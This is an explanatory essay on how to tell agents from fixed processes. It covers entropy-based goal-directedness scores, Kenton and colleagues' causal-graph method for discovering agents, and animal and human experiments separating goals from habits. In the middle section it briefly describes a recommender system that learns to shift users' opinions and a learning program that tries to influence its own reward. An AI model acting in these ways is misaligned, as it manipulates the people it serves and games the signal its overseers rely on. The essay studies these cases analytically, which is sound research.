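For the mouse on the ice, going right has an expected utility of 0.70 and going left 0.30, so a mouse that goes right with probability r has an expected utility of 0.30 + 0.40r. Each expected utility corresponds to exactly one value of r, so the policy with that r is the most random one with that expected utility. The highest expected utility, 0.70, requires r = 1. This policy assigns probability 1 to every choice of the always-right mouse, and log₂ 1 = 0. A uniform guess assigns each choice probability ½, and log₂ ½ = −1. The score is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

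The clockwork mouse has the same decision rule and faces the same ice and cheese. Nothing else enters the formula, so it also scores one bit. A clockwork mouse that always went left and usually missed the cheese would score one bit too, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score.

The method of Orseau and colleagues gave the same film a probability of one half. This doesn't conflict with the MEG result, because MEG compares an agent with something that chooses at random, and a mouse that always goes right is clearly not choosing at random. MEG never compares an agent with a fixed rule such as "always go right", so a high score is no evidence against a fixed process.

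In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimising a random reward function than from drawing a policy at random. They also try sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most places. Counting policies directly is impractical, so they train a classifier to predict how a policy was produced, and convert p, its probability that the policy came from optimising a reward, into the ratio p/(1 − p).

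In random environments with ten states and four actions, the policies that scored high tended to keep moving and to reach states with many onward options. Tests in a simulated taxi game were inconclusive. For the mouse on the ice, the ratio is 1, because going right is optimal for half of all random rewards on the two squares, and half of all deterministic policies go right.

### Accidental optimality

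Kenton and colleagues read Orseau and colleagues as defining agents by how far a goal compresses their behaviour, and they make two objections to this definition. One is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, every policy already has a very short description, which a goal can't shorten. The mouse on the ice supports this objection, since any film of it leaves the probability that it is an agent at one half.

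Their other objection is that the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accidentally optimal system, such as the rock that happens to fit a pipe, for an agent. This counterexample is not clear-cut, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as "it wants to block the pipe", and a sensible prior over devices could favour the first description. MEG gives the rock zero if staying put is its only option, but the maximum if the modeller treats its size as a decision with several possible values, only one of which blocks the flow. The clockwork mouse with four sensors is a harder case, because both methods give it the same score as a living mouse that behaves the same way.

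A follower of Dennett can reply that this is no mistake. The view is only that treating the system as an agent predicts its behaviour, and it does. Someone who knows where the cheese is can predict where the clockwork mouse will go without opening it up. A good prediction doesn't depend on how the mouse came to behave that way.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves open which behaviour the predictions have to cover. While the ice stays the same, "it wants cheese" predicts both mice equally well. If the ice changed so that the mice usually slipped, and the living mouse had time to learn this, the description would still work for the living mouse but fail for the clockwork one. Dennett asks for many reliable predictions, so a defender could say that the clockwork mouse was never as good an agent as it seemed. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on behaviour under new conditions,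 which isn't in the record.

### What the observer has to know already

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Two of their weaker cases are a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random looks the same as searching, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. In both cases no choice affects the utility, so every policy has a MEG of zero, which seems right.

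Their point that a goal can be described in more or less detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer has to choose which of these to test. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could agree with much of this and still insist that the fit is an objective fact.

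In practice, judging from behaviour whether a system is an agent depends on three assumptions. One is that the observer knows how the environment works. MacDermott and colleagues say they cannot compute MEG from observational data alone, because they need to run other policies in the environment. For instance, the film of the always-right mouse does not rule out a floor on which the mouse's choice has no effect, where MEG would be zero instead of one bit. The environment is also much harder to model when it contains other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of two mice competing for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do.

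The observer also has to limit the candidate goals, for example to four balloons or to functions of chosen variables. The observer must then assume a particular way that agents turn goals into actions, which sets aside the ambiguity between planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The observer also needs a prior, or at least a baseline to compare agents with. Orseau and colleagues use a weighted list of devices, and MacDermott and colleagues use random choice.

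MacDermott and colleagues think the main drawback of their measure is that a score may not carry over to new conditions. A system can appear to pursue one goal only because that goal has coincided with another in the conditions so far. They suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate the real goals from the spurious ones.

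## The view that the environment's mechanisms must be changed

If the ice changed so that both mice usually slipped, and both had plenty of episodes to learn this, the living mouse would start heading left and the clockwork mouse would not. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. To test for this, the experimenter has to change how the environment works and give the system time to learn about the change.

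The definition starts from Dennett's idea that reasons influence what an agent does, as expected profits influence a firm's prices. Kenton and colleagues say that readers can treat the definition as an alternative to the intentional stance or as an elaboration of it. The experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which variable is the decision or what the system's goal is. The method works for a given set of variables and under certain assumptions, according to *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which reprints the abstract of the 2023 journal version.

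### The two mice under new conditions

With p as the chance that the mouse keeps its footing and q as the chance that the cheese is on the right, heading right finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and heading left finds it with the remaining probability. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of heading right:

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

This is positive if p and q are on the same side of 0.5, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The table shows what each mouse does after it has had time to learn the new conditions.

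| Conditions | Chance of cheese if right | Chance of cheese if left | Living mouse | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | Right |
| q moves to 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left | Right |
| p moves to 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left | Right |
| p moves to 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right | Right |
| p moves to 0.25 and q to 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | Right |

The experimenter can tell the two mice apart by moving the cheese to the other side or by making the ice slippery enough. Changing p only to 0.6 makes the living mouse worse off, but going right is still its best choice, so the experimenter sees no difference between the mice. An intervention has to be large enough to change the best choice. Changing p and q together also fails to distinguish the mice here, because the two changes cancel out.

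A real mouse may not switch as soon as another rule becomes better. If it accepts any rule that yields within 0.1 of the maximum expected cheese, then with q = 0.9 it might keep heading right until p fell below about 0.44. At p = 0.25, heading right would yield 0.4 less than the maximum, so even this mouse would switch.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, similarly allow for imperfect agents. They study tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment and some change in the environment would change the best policy. An observer who knows the agent's best policy under a large enough range of changes can almost always reconstruct a causal model of the part of the environment that matters to the agent's utility. If the agent's policies fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall.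 The result doesn't identify agents, because it assumes that the system is an agent with a known utility, but it suggests that experiments of this kind can still work when the agent is somewhat imperfect.

A switch is stronger evidence of a decision-maker than a failure to switch is of a fixed process. A mouse that always heads right may be clockwork, but it may also be a living mouse that hasn't had time to learn, or one that wants something that neither the ice nor the cheese affects.

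### Finding the arrows between mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general procedure for drawing a mechanised causal graph, called leave-one-out causal discovery. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, gives the first variable different values and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it changes for at least one pair of values, under at least one setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws the arrow. Since everything else is fixed, the arrow represents a direct effect. The procedure works even if the mechanisms form loops.

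The mouse example has three object-level variables and three mechanism variables, which makes 30 ordered pairs to test. With q fixed at 0.9, moving p from 0.75 to 0.25 changes the living mouse's decision rule, so there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃. With p fixed at 0.75, moving q from 0.9 to 0.1 also changes the rule, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. No arrows run the other way, because changing the mouse's rule doesn't affect the ice or where the cheese goes. The tests also give D → X and X → U, but no arrow from D to U, because the mouse's choice doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese once the experimenter has fixed the mouse's square.

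The graph for the clockwork mouse is the same except that no arrow enters D̃. Jørgensen and colleagues make a similar distinction. Because a constant utility would make every variable an agent, they call an agent non-trivial only if its decision rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. By this definition, the clockwork mouse is at most a trivial agent.

### Separating what a system values from what it uses

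The living mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, although it only wants the cheese. To show that it only wants the cheese, the experimenter has to break the link between the two. Kenton and colleagues define a structural mechanism intervention as a change to a variable's mechanism that makes the variable independent of its object-level parents. For example, the experimenter could give the mouse cheese in half of all episodes, regardless of the mouse's position. Because this is a mechanism intervention, the mouse has time to learn that its position no longer matters.

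An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is a terminal edge if it passes a test with two parts:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ after structural mechanism interventions have stopped W from affecting its children, the variables directly downstream of it.
2. Ṽ stops responding to W̃ after structural mechanism interventions have stopped V from affecting its own children.

The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the first part. The ice mattered to the mouse only because it affected whether the mouse got cheese. Once the mouse gets cheese half the time regardless of its square, it has no reason to change direction when p moves from 0.75 to 0.25.

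The arrow from Ũ to D̃ satisfies the first part automatically, because U has no children. For the second part, the experimenter replaces the ice with a moving floor that carries the mouse left or right at random, regardless of which way it heads. Moving the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to change its choice, so the arrow is terminal.

The second part excludes systems that respond to a change for reasons unrelated to the effects of their actions. Suppose a toymaker links a clockwork mouse's steering to the cheese dispenser, so that resetting q from 0.9 to 0.1 turns the mouse round. This toy passes the first part. But the linkage also turns it round on the moving floor, where its direction makes no difference, so it fails the second. If the toymaker added linkages until the toy responded correctly to every combination of floor and dispenser, it would meet Kenton and colleagues' definition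 of an agent.

The test also separates most of the mice that looked alike in the film.

| Mouse | Responds to q | Responds to p | Responds to p when cheese no longer depends on position | Valued variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese | Yes | Yes | No | U |
| Likes the right-hand square | No | Yes | Yes | X |
| Enjoys heading right | No | No | No | None found |
| Clockwork | No | No | No | None found |

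The mouse that enjoys heading right still looks like a fixed process. To identify it as a decision-maker, the modeller would have to add a variable for its enjoyment, and an experimenter would have to make heading right unpleasant.

### Turning terminal edges into labels

Once the terminal edges are in place, a variable is labelled a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, a utility if one leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. The living mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from Ũ to D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. The clockwork mouse's graph has no terminal edges, so all its variables are chance variables and it is an ordinary causal network.

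Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of one or more terminal edges connects them, regardless of the edges' direction. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a program makes two decisions in a row, and a person may override either one. Both of the program's decision rules respond to how the overriding works, but only the edges from the utility are terminal. These edges connect both decisions to the same utility, so the procedure assigns the decisions to one agent.

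Kenton and colleagues also give a reverse algorithm, which derives the arrows of the mechanised causal graph from an influence diagram. It uses Koller and Milch's criterion for whether a change in one part of a game can affect the best rule at a given decision. A modeller can use the algorithm to predict which arrows the experiments should reveal if the diagram is correct.

Some mechanised graphs contain information missing from the corresponding influence diagram. In an earlier paper, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. The model would describe the user's original opinions, so the recommender should gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues object that companies commonly fit such models to past click data. A change in how people react to recommendations would then alter the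 predictions, which would alter the recommender's policy. By their definition, the recommender would be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

The influence diagram is the same whether or not the predictions depend on past reactions, but the mechanised graph shows this dependence as an arrow into the mechanism for predicted clicks. Predicted clicks are still not a decision, because they have no children in the graph and therefore no downstream effect whose removal could stop the response. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can rely on an influence diagram to analyse incentives only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of its chance and utility variables.

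### The assumptions and the proof

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct influence diagram under five assumptions.

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Its decisions and utilities form a single group, connected by the paths from decisions to utilities, and no such path connects it to another agent's group.
- Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent plays a best response in every situation that could arise. This is known as a subgame perfect equilibrium, and it requires the agents to find out about the changes.
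- When several decision rules are equally good in every situation, an agent always picks among them in the same order. It therefore never switches rules without a reason.
- Terminal edges enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way, or give it any constant value if it has no parents.

If the true system is a causal game that satisfies these assumptions, the procedure returns exactly that game's graph, with every variable correctly labelled and every decision assigned to the right agent (Theorem 1).

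The proof constructs an experiment that is guaranteed to reveal each decision. The first assumption ensures that a path leads from the decision D to one of the agent's utilities, U, without passing through another of its utilities. The experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that U is 1 when D is 1 and 0 when D is 0. Variables off the path are set so that they don't depend on D. The agent therefore chooses 1. The experimenter then makes U the opposite of the variable before it, so that U is 1 when D is 0, and the agent switches to 0. In the mouse example, the experimenter would remove the ice and put the cheese always on the right, then always on the left.

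The switch shows that D̃ responds to Ũ, and the response doesn't depend on anything downstream of U. If the experimenter stops D from affecting its children, all decision rules have the same expected utility. By the third assumption, the agent then keeps to one rule, and the edge from Ũ to D̃ is terminal.

A variable that is not a utility cannot have an outgoing terminal edge. Once the experimenter has stopped the variable from affecting its children and fixed the other mechanisms, changing its mechanism cannot change anyone's expected utility, so no agent has a reason to respond. The grouping into agents follows from the first assumption, because the terminal edges connect each agent's decisions to its utilities and never connect variables of different agents.

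The remaining step, that the procedure never labels a chance variable as a decision, follows immediately because the fourth assumption states it. The theorem therefore assumes that only agents can pass the two-part test rather than proving it. Anyone who doubts that only agents can pass would have to dispute the definition, not the mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues say that weaker conditions are enough to find every decision, though they may also produce false positives. The model must include the utility, or a variable on the path from the decision to the utility, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent's policy can respond to.

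Without the fourth assumption, the procedure will label as a decision any variable whose mechanism responds in the right pattern, whatever causes the response. Ties can also cause errors. Suppose the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it goes, and happens to drift from right to left after the experimenter changes the ice. The experimenter may conclude that the mouse cares about its position. If it drifts on the moving floor after the cheese has moved, the arrow from Ũ to D̃ fails the second part of the test, and the procedure misses the decision. The weaker conditions omit the assumption about ties, but it seems necessary for finding every decision.

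### An actor and a critic

*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that influence diagrams can help researchers see what incentives a training setup creates before they train anything. A wrong diagram can lead them to infer the wrong incentives, as happened with a common type of learning program that is the main example in *Discovering Agents*.

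The program has a critic, Q, which predicts the reward for each available action, and an actor, A, which picks an action. The action affects the state of the world, S, which determines the actual reward, R. The actor's utility, Y, is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², so the critic does best when its prediction matches the actual reward.

Suppose one button gives a reward of 3 and another gives 5. If the critic predicts both rewards correctly, the actor presses the second button. The experimenter then raises the first button's reward to 7. If the critic has time to learn, its predictions become 7 and 5, and the actor switches to the first button. If the experimenter instead fixes the critic's rule, the predictions remain 3 and 5, and the actor stays with the second. The critic therefore responds directly to how actions affect the world, while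 the actor responds only through the critic. The procedure finds terminal edges from Ỹ to Ã and from W̃ to Q̃, so it identifies two agents with one decision each.

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that an apparently reasonable diagram of this program treats only the critic as an agent. The state and the reward do not lie on the path from the critic's decision to its utility, so under the standard analysis the program would have no incentive to influence them, although in practice it tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues attribute the error to a missing agent. With two agents in the diagram, the single-agent incentive analysis doesn't apply.

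Kenton and colleagues also suggest a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and shows one agent choosing actions to maximise reward. This diagram gives the expected incentives, but they offer no proof that it is a legitimate simplification. Jørgensen and colleagues supply one by showing that changing mechanisms in the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same results as simplifying first and then making the corresponding changes in the coarse model. In the coarse model, the actor's rule is always a best response with the reward as its utility.

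The same program therefore contains one agent or two, depending on how much detail the model includes. But Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a coarse variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if the mechanisms behind it are all fixed processes. This holds as long as the coarse model keeps all the information about the variable's parents and every change in the coarse model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

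### Two cases the procedure gets wrong

Kenton and colleagues give two examples in which the first assumption fails. One is an assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a person whose preferences only the person knows. The robot can only watch what the person does. Each makes two decisions, and they share a utility. Terminal edges run from this utility's mechanism to all four decision rules, so the procedure merges the person and the robot into one agent.

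This merged agent would know the preferences when it made the person's first decision but forget them by the time it made the robot's. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is correct and only the grouping is wrong. They suggest that sufficient recall might help. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between its own decision rules form no loops, so a loop within a group could indicate that the group contains more than one agent.

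In the other example, an agent's decision doesn't lead to its own utility. Suppose a café owner decides each morning whether to bake cakes, which costs the owner nothing. A customer, who enjoys visits more when there are cakes, decides whether to come without knowing whether the owner has baked that day. The owner makes money if the customer comes. On any given day, baking affects the customer's enjoyment but not the owner's income. But a habit of baking raises the owner's income, because the customer learns of the habit and visits more often.

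The procedure identifies the customer as an agent but misses the owner. To test the owner's rule, the experimenter fixes the customer's rule, and baking then makes no difference to the owner's income. The owner therefore has no reason to respond to any change, so both the baking and the income look like chance variables.

Kenton and colleagues' assumptions rule out agents who use their own decision rule to influence other people's. Jørgensen and colleagues define first-mover rationality for an agent that expects others to adapt to what it does. An owner who reasoned this way would bake to attract the customer. Kenton and colleagues leave open which real agents learn to do this, and how to extend their procedure to find them.

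### Ideal players and real ones

The theorem assumes that agents reach equilibrium after every intervention. It does not describe how they learn, or what an experimenter would see if they were still learning. The arrows also depend on how agents choose, which Mishra and colleagues make explicit by specifying a standard of rationality before drawing the arrows. An agent that follows a different standard may respond to different mechanisms.

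Games with several equilibria pose another problem, because the players could move from one equilibrium to another for no outside reason, and an experimenter might mistake this for a response to an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a standard game in which two people each choose between the opera and a football match. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 if both go to the opera, 1 and 2 if both go to the football, and 0 each if they go to different events. Both going to the opera is one equilibrium, and both going to the football is another. In a third, each person chooses at random but is more likely to pick their own favourite.

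Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the mechanisms always settle in a unique way. Leave-one-out discovery also helps because it fixes the second person's decision rule while testing the first person's, although this is much harder to do with people than with programs. If the second person goes to the opera more than a third of the time, the first should always go to the opera. If the second goes less often than that, the first should always go to the football.

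In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up partly by the same researchers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accept that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient only for ideal game-theoretic players. For other systems, they treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A researcher could measure how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards and how wide a range of changes it can handle. Speed can vary enormously. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. These measures would partly address a criticism in MacDermott and colleagues' paper on MEG that the original procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer.

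### The cost of the experiments

Replying to a reader of Kenton and colleagues' summary on the Alignment Forum, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly how the number of pairs to test grows. But to rule out an arrow, leave-one-out discovery also has to try every setting of the other variables. With ten variables that each take two values, this could mean 5,120 different experiments, and those that change mechanisms may each need a new period of learning.

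More efficient methods exist, but they usually require further assumptions. Kenton also suggested reducing the number of variables by merging them, and expected this would rarely change whether the model contained any agents, though it could change how many agents there were and which variables were decisions.

Tom Everitt, another of the paper's authors, replied that the work's main value is conceptual, because the experiments specify what would count as evidence and so make claims about agents more precise even if nobody runs them. When a critic pointed out that the paper repeatedly mentions empirical data and real systems, Everitt conceded that he had put the point slightly too strongly, and said it was important that the experiments could in principle detect agents. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it means the algorithm serves mainly as a standard for judging more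 practical experiments, rather than as a method researchers can apply directly.

### Letting the system find out

Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of agents, raised a more basic difficulty on the forum. The definition is clear once somebody has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come already divided. It is hard to say, for example, what an ant's policy is, or which earlier events represent the effects of its actions. Everitt answered that repeated play provides a natural division, as in the bandit example. This works well for the mouse, whose episodes all have the same form, but helps less with a system that never faces the same situation twice.

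Roman Leventov criticized the summary that Kenton and colleagues posted on the website LessWrong. He argues that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it or observe it separately. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, since they advise modellers in their paper to make clear how they would measure and change each mechanism. They disagree with Leventov about how often modellers can do this in the real world.

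Leventov also objects to the assumption that decision rules stay fixed within an episode. People can change their policy after a single event. For example, someone who slips once on an icy path may immediately start walking on the grass. A one-off change meant as an object-level intervention could then have the effect of a mechanism intervention. The experimenter could shorten the episodes so that the slip and the next step fell in different ones, but if an agent can rethink its plans at any moment, there may be no episode short enough.

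The opposite mistake is to intend a mechanism intervention but make a change that the system never notices. An experimenter can tell a person that the rules have changed, but has to find a way to check that a mouse has learned what its actions now do.

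## Animal experiments that separate goal-directed actions from habits

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on rats since the early 1980s. They call an action goal-directed if the animal performs it because of the outcome it expects and how much it currently wants that outcome. A habit is a response triggered by a familiar situation, regardless of the response's current consequences. A hungry rat pressing a lever for food looks the same in both cases, so the experimenter changes the consequences of pressing and checks whether the rat presses less.

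### Outcome devaluation

The standard method, outcome devaluation, makes the food unattractive while the rat is away from the lever. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The experimenters then paired eating one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. This gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food.

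When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it delivered no food. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to one of the foods. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

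The test has to take place without food. If pressing delivered the pellets, each press would have an unpleasant result, and the rats could learn during the test to stop. Without food, they can only combine two things they learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) show that the effect of putting rats off a reward depends on whether the reward is present during the test. They trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, and rewarded them with sugar solution in a single session. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately pulled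 the chain less than the others did, but pressed the lever just as often. When the sugar returned, these rats quickly cut back on both actions.

In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sugar session. Before the test, half of them tasted the sugar again and the other half tasted only water. The rats that tasted the sugar again performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat may have to taste the food again to discover that it no longer likes it. Rescorla had found that rats could reduce their responding without tasting the food again, and Balleine and colleagues suggest that whether they need to depends on how close the action is to the delivery of the food. A rat that keeps performing the action may therefore be relying on out-of-date information about the food.

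### Short and extended training

Adams followed up the first study in 1982 by varying the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after developing an aversion to the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually ties pressing to the sight of the lever and the cage, until the rat presses regardless of the food's value.

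Later results complicate the account that extended training makes responding insensitive to devaluation. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, compared groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training. Only the rats with 8 days of training were sensitive to devaluation. The rats with 2 days had hardly had time to form a habit, so something other than habit must have made them insensitive.

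The basic effect after short training is more dependable. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before each test, they had 45 minutes of free access to either that flavour or another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

The reward schedule also matters. In *Ethanol exposure interacts with training conditions to influence behavioral adaptation*, Mangieri, Cofresí and Gonzales (2014) cite their earlier finding that rats working for sugar solution with alcohol were insensitive to devaluation if the next reward became available after a varying time. Rats that had to make a varying number of presses for each reward stayed sensitive. This may be because pressing faster earns little extra on the timed schedule, so the rat gets less evidence that pressing affects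 how much reward it receives.

### Contingency degradation

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before and changes what pressing does. Psychologists measure the link between action and outcome by

ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

Suppose a press produces a reward with probability 0.6 and waiting produces nothing, so ΔP is 0.6. The experimenter can add free rewards until a reward is as likely after waiting as after pressing, which lowers ΔP to 0, or more likely after waiting, which makes ΔP negative. A goal-directed animal should then press less, even if it is just as hungry.

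In an influence diagram, pressing is D, food delivery is X, and the benefit to the rat is U. Devaluation changes Ũ, the mechanism that determines how much the food benefits the rat. Contingency degradation changes X̃, the mechanism that determines how food depends on pressing. An agent playing a best response should adjust to both changes, but real animals may adjust to only one. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which damage to structures in the hippocampus left rats insensitive to contingency degradation but still sensitive to devaluation.

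The size of the change matters here, as it did for the mouse on the ice. If ΔP falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and pressing has no downside, pressing is still the best policy. Molinero and colleagues raise this point against Vaghi and colleagues' study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients pressed more than healthy people mainly when the link between pressing and reward was weak but still positive, so they may simply have been collecting as many rewards as they could.

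A habit differs from a fixed process because it can change once the animal experiences new consequences. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013), rats that had received amphetamine pressed as much for devalued food as for valued food when no food arrived, but pressed less for the devalued food once food was delivered. Kenton and colleagues give a system time to learn from new consequences, so such a rat would count as an agent by their definition. During a ten-minute test without food, it looks like a fixed process. The devaluation test is stricter because the animal must work out the new best action before experiencing its results. However, it is less complete than the terminal-edge test because the experimenter does not check whether the response to devaluation disappears when pressing has no effect.

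### Failed attempts to create habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues tested whether repetition turns actions into habits in people, and reported in 2009 that it did. Their 31 participants pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce an effect of this kind, and failed each time.

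| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid shocks with a foot pedal | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| Avoid loud noises with a foot pedal | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Press keys for coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins now reduced the score |
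| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day | 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day | 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses by 74% on average for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. Longer training did not significantly change this pattern. The New York participants who trained for one day averaged 1,897 presses and those who trained for three days averaged 8,642, but the two groups were similarly sensitive to devaluation. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those in the middle group.

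Not all of these were close copies of the 2009 study, and some gave only weak evidence against an effect. In a larger replication, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022), four laboratories tested more than 300 people on the snack task and again found no significant effect of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that people low in the emotional component of stress did become more habitual with training, while highly stressed people were already habitual after moderate training.

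Contingency tests have also failed to show that more training makes people's actions habitual. Molinero and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants pressed keys for coins, with 24 two-minute blocks of training for one signal and 6 for another. They then changed ΔP from 0.6 to −0.3, so that pressing made coins less likely. In the largest experiment, with 147 people, the response rate fell from 0.91 to 0.40 per second for the heavily trained signal and from 0.91 to 0.38 for the other.

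### Habit or weak manipulation

The failure to find an effect of training has two opposite explanations. Pool and colleagues found that most people in both training groups hardly adjusted their pressing after devaluation. They proposed that the task creates habits within a day, so further training could add little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, reply that many of these people still wanted the snack, knew they wouldn't have to eat it straight away, and may have been saving it for later or pressing out of boredom.

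To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars worth money. After training, they told 107 participants that one of the two would now cost them money. A statistical analysis sorted the participants into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. The weaker adjusters made up 44% of the people with one day of training but only 23% of those with three days, the reverse of what habit formation predicts. Some of the weaker adjusters had pressed so rarely during training that stopping completely hardly changed their score, so the small change did not mean they were insensitive.

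People who rated the devalued reward as more pleasant also tended to adjust their pressing less. The correlation between the effectiveness of devaluation and the change in pressing was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the data from Pool and colleagues and from a similar study by Gera and colleagues. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the persistence. The new experiment also had no comparison group that ate snacks, and being told about a loss may encourage people to think about consequences more than feeling full does. But the experiment undermines the claim that most people form a habit on this task within a day.

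Beliefs about contingency raise a similar problem. Molinero and colleagues found that people who kept pressing after the reversal were more likely to think that pressing still produced coins. Given that belief, pressing was sensible. *Kicking the habit* (De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues, 2018) reports similar evidence from another test, where people's knowledge of outcomes could have guided their apparently habitual responses.

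A person might also have formed a habit and suppressed it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised responses to four signals and then had to change two of them. Longer practice led to more habitual errors, but only when people had very little time to respond. The evidence from tests under time pressure is still inconclusive, however. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) describes different results from devaluation and from changing the correct response. The study used separate groups for the two tasks and had no group with minimal training, so the comparison is tentative.

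Habit researchers would have stronger evidence from a test that predicts something more specific than a lack of change. *Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) offers such a test for rats, using two levers and signals associated with each. A rat acting from habit should favour the lever that matches the current signal, even after the food has lost its value. A rat that was merely confused or restless would have no reason to favour that lever.

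### Powers's test for the controlled variable

An older experiment tests which variable a system acts to keep steady. The control theorist William Powers described it in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. The experimenter guesses the variable, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nothing resisted, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable barely moves because the system's actions cancel the disturbance, the guess may be right. If it moves as far as predicted, the experimenter tries another variable.

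Powers demonstrated this with two rubber bands knotted together. One person holds one end and tries to keep the knot over a dot while the experimenter pulls the other end around. The person moves their hand however they must to keep the knot there, though an onlooker may think they are mirroring the experimenter's movements. A passive record could easily mislead, because the hand moves a great deal and the knot hardly moves, even though the hand holds the knot in place.

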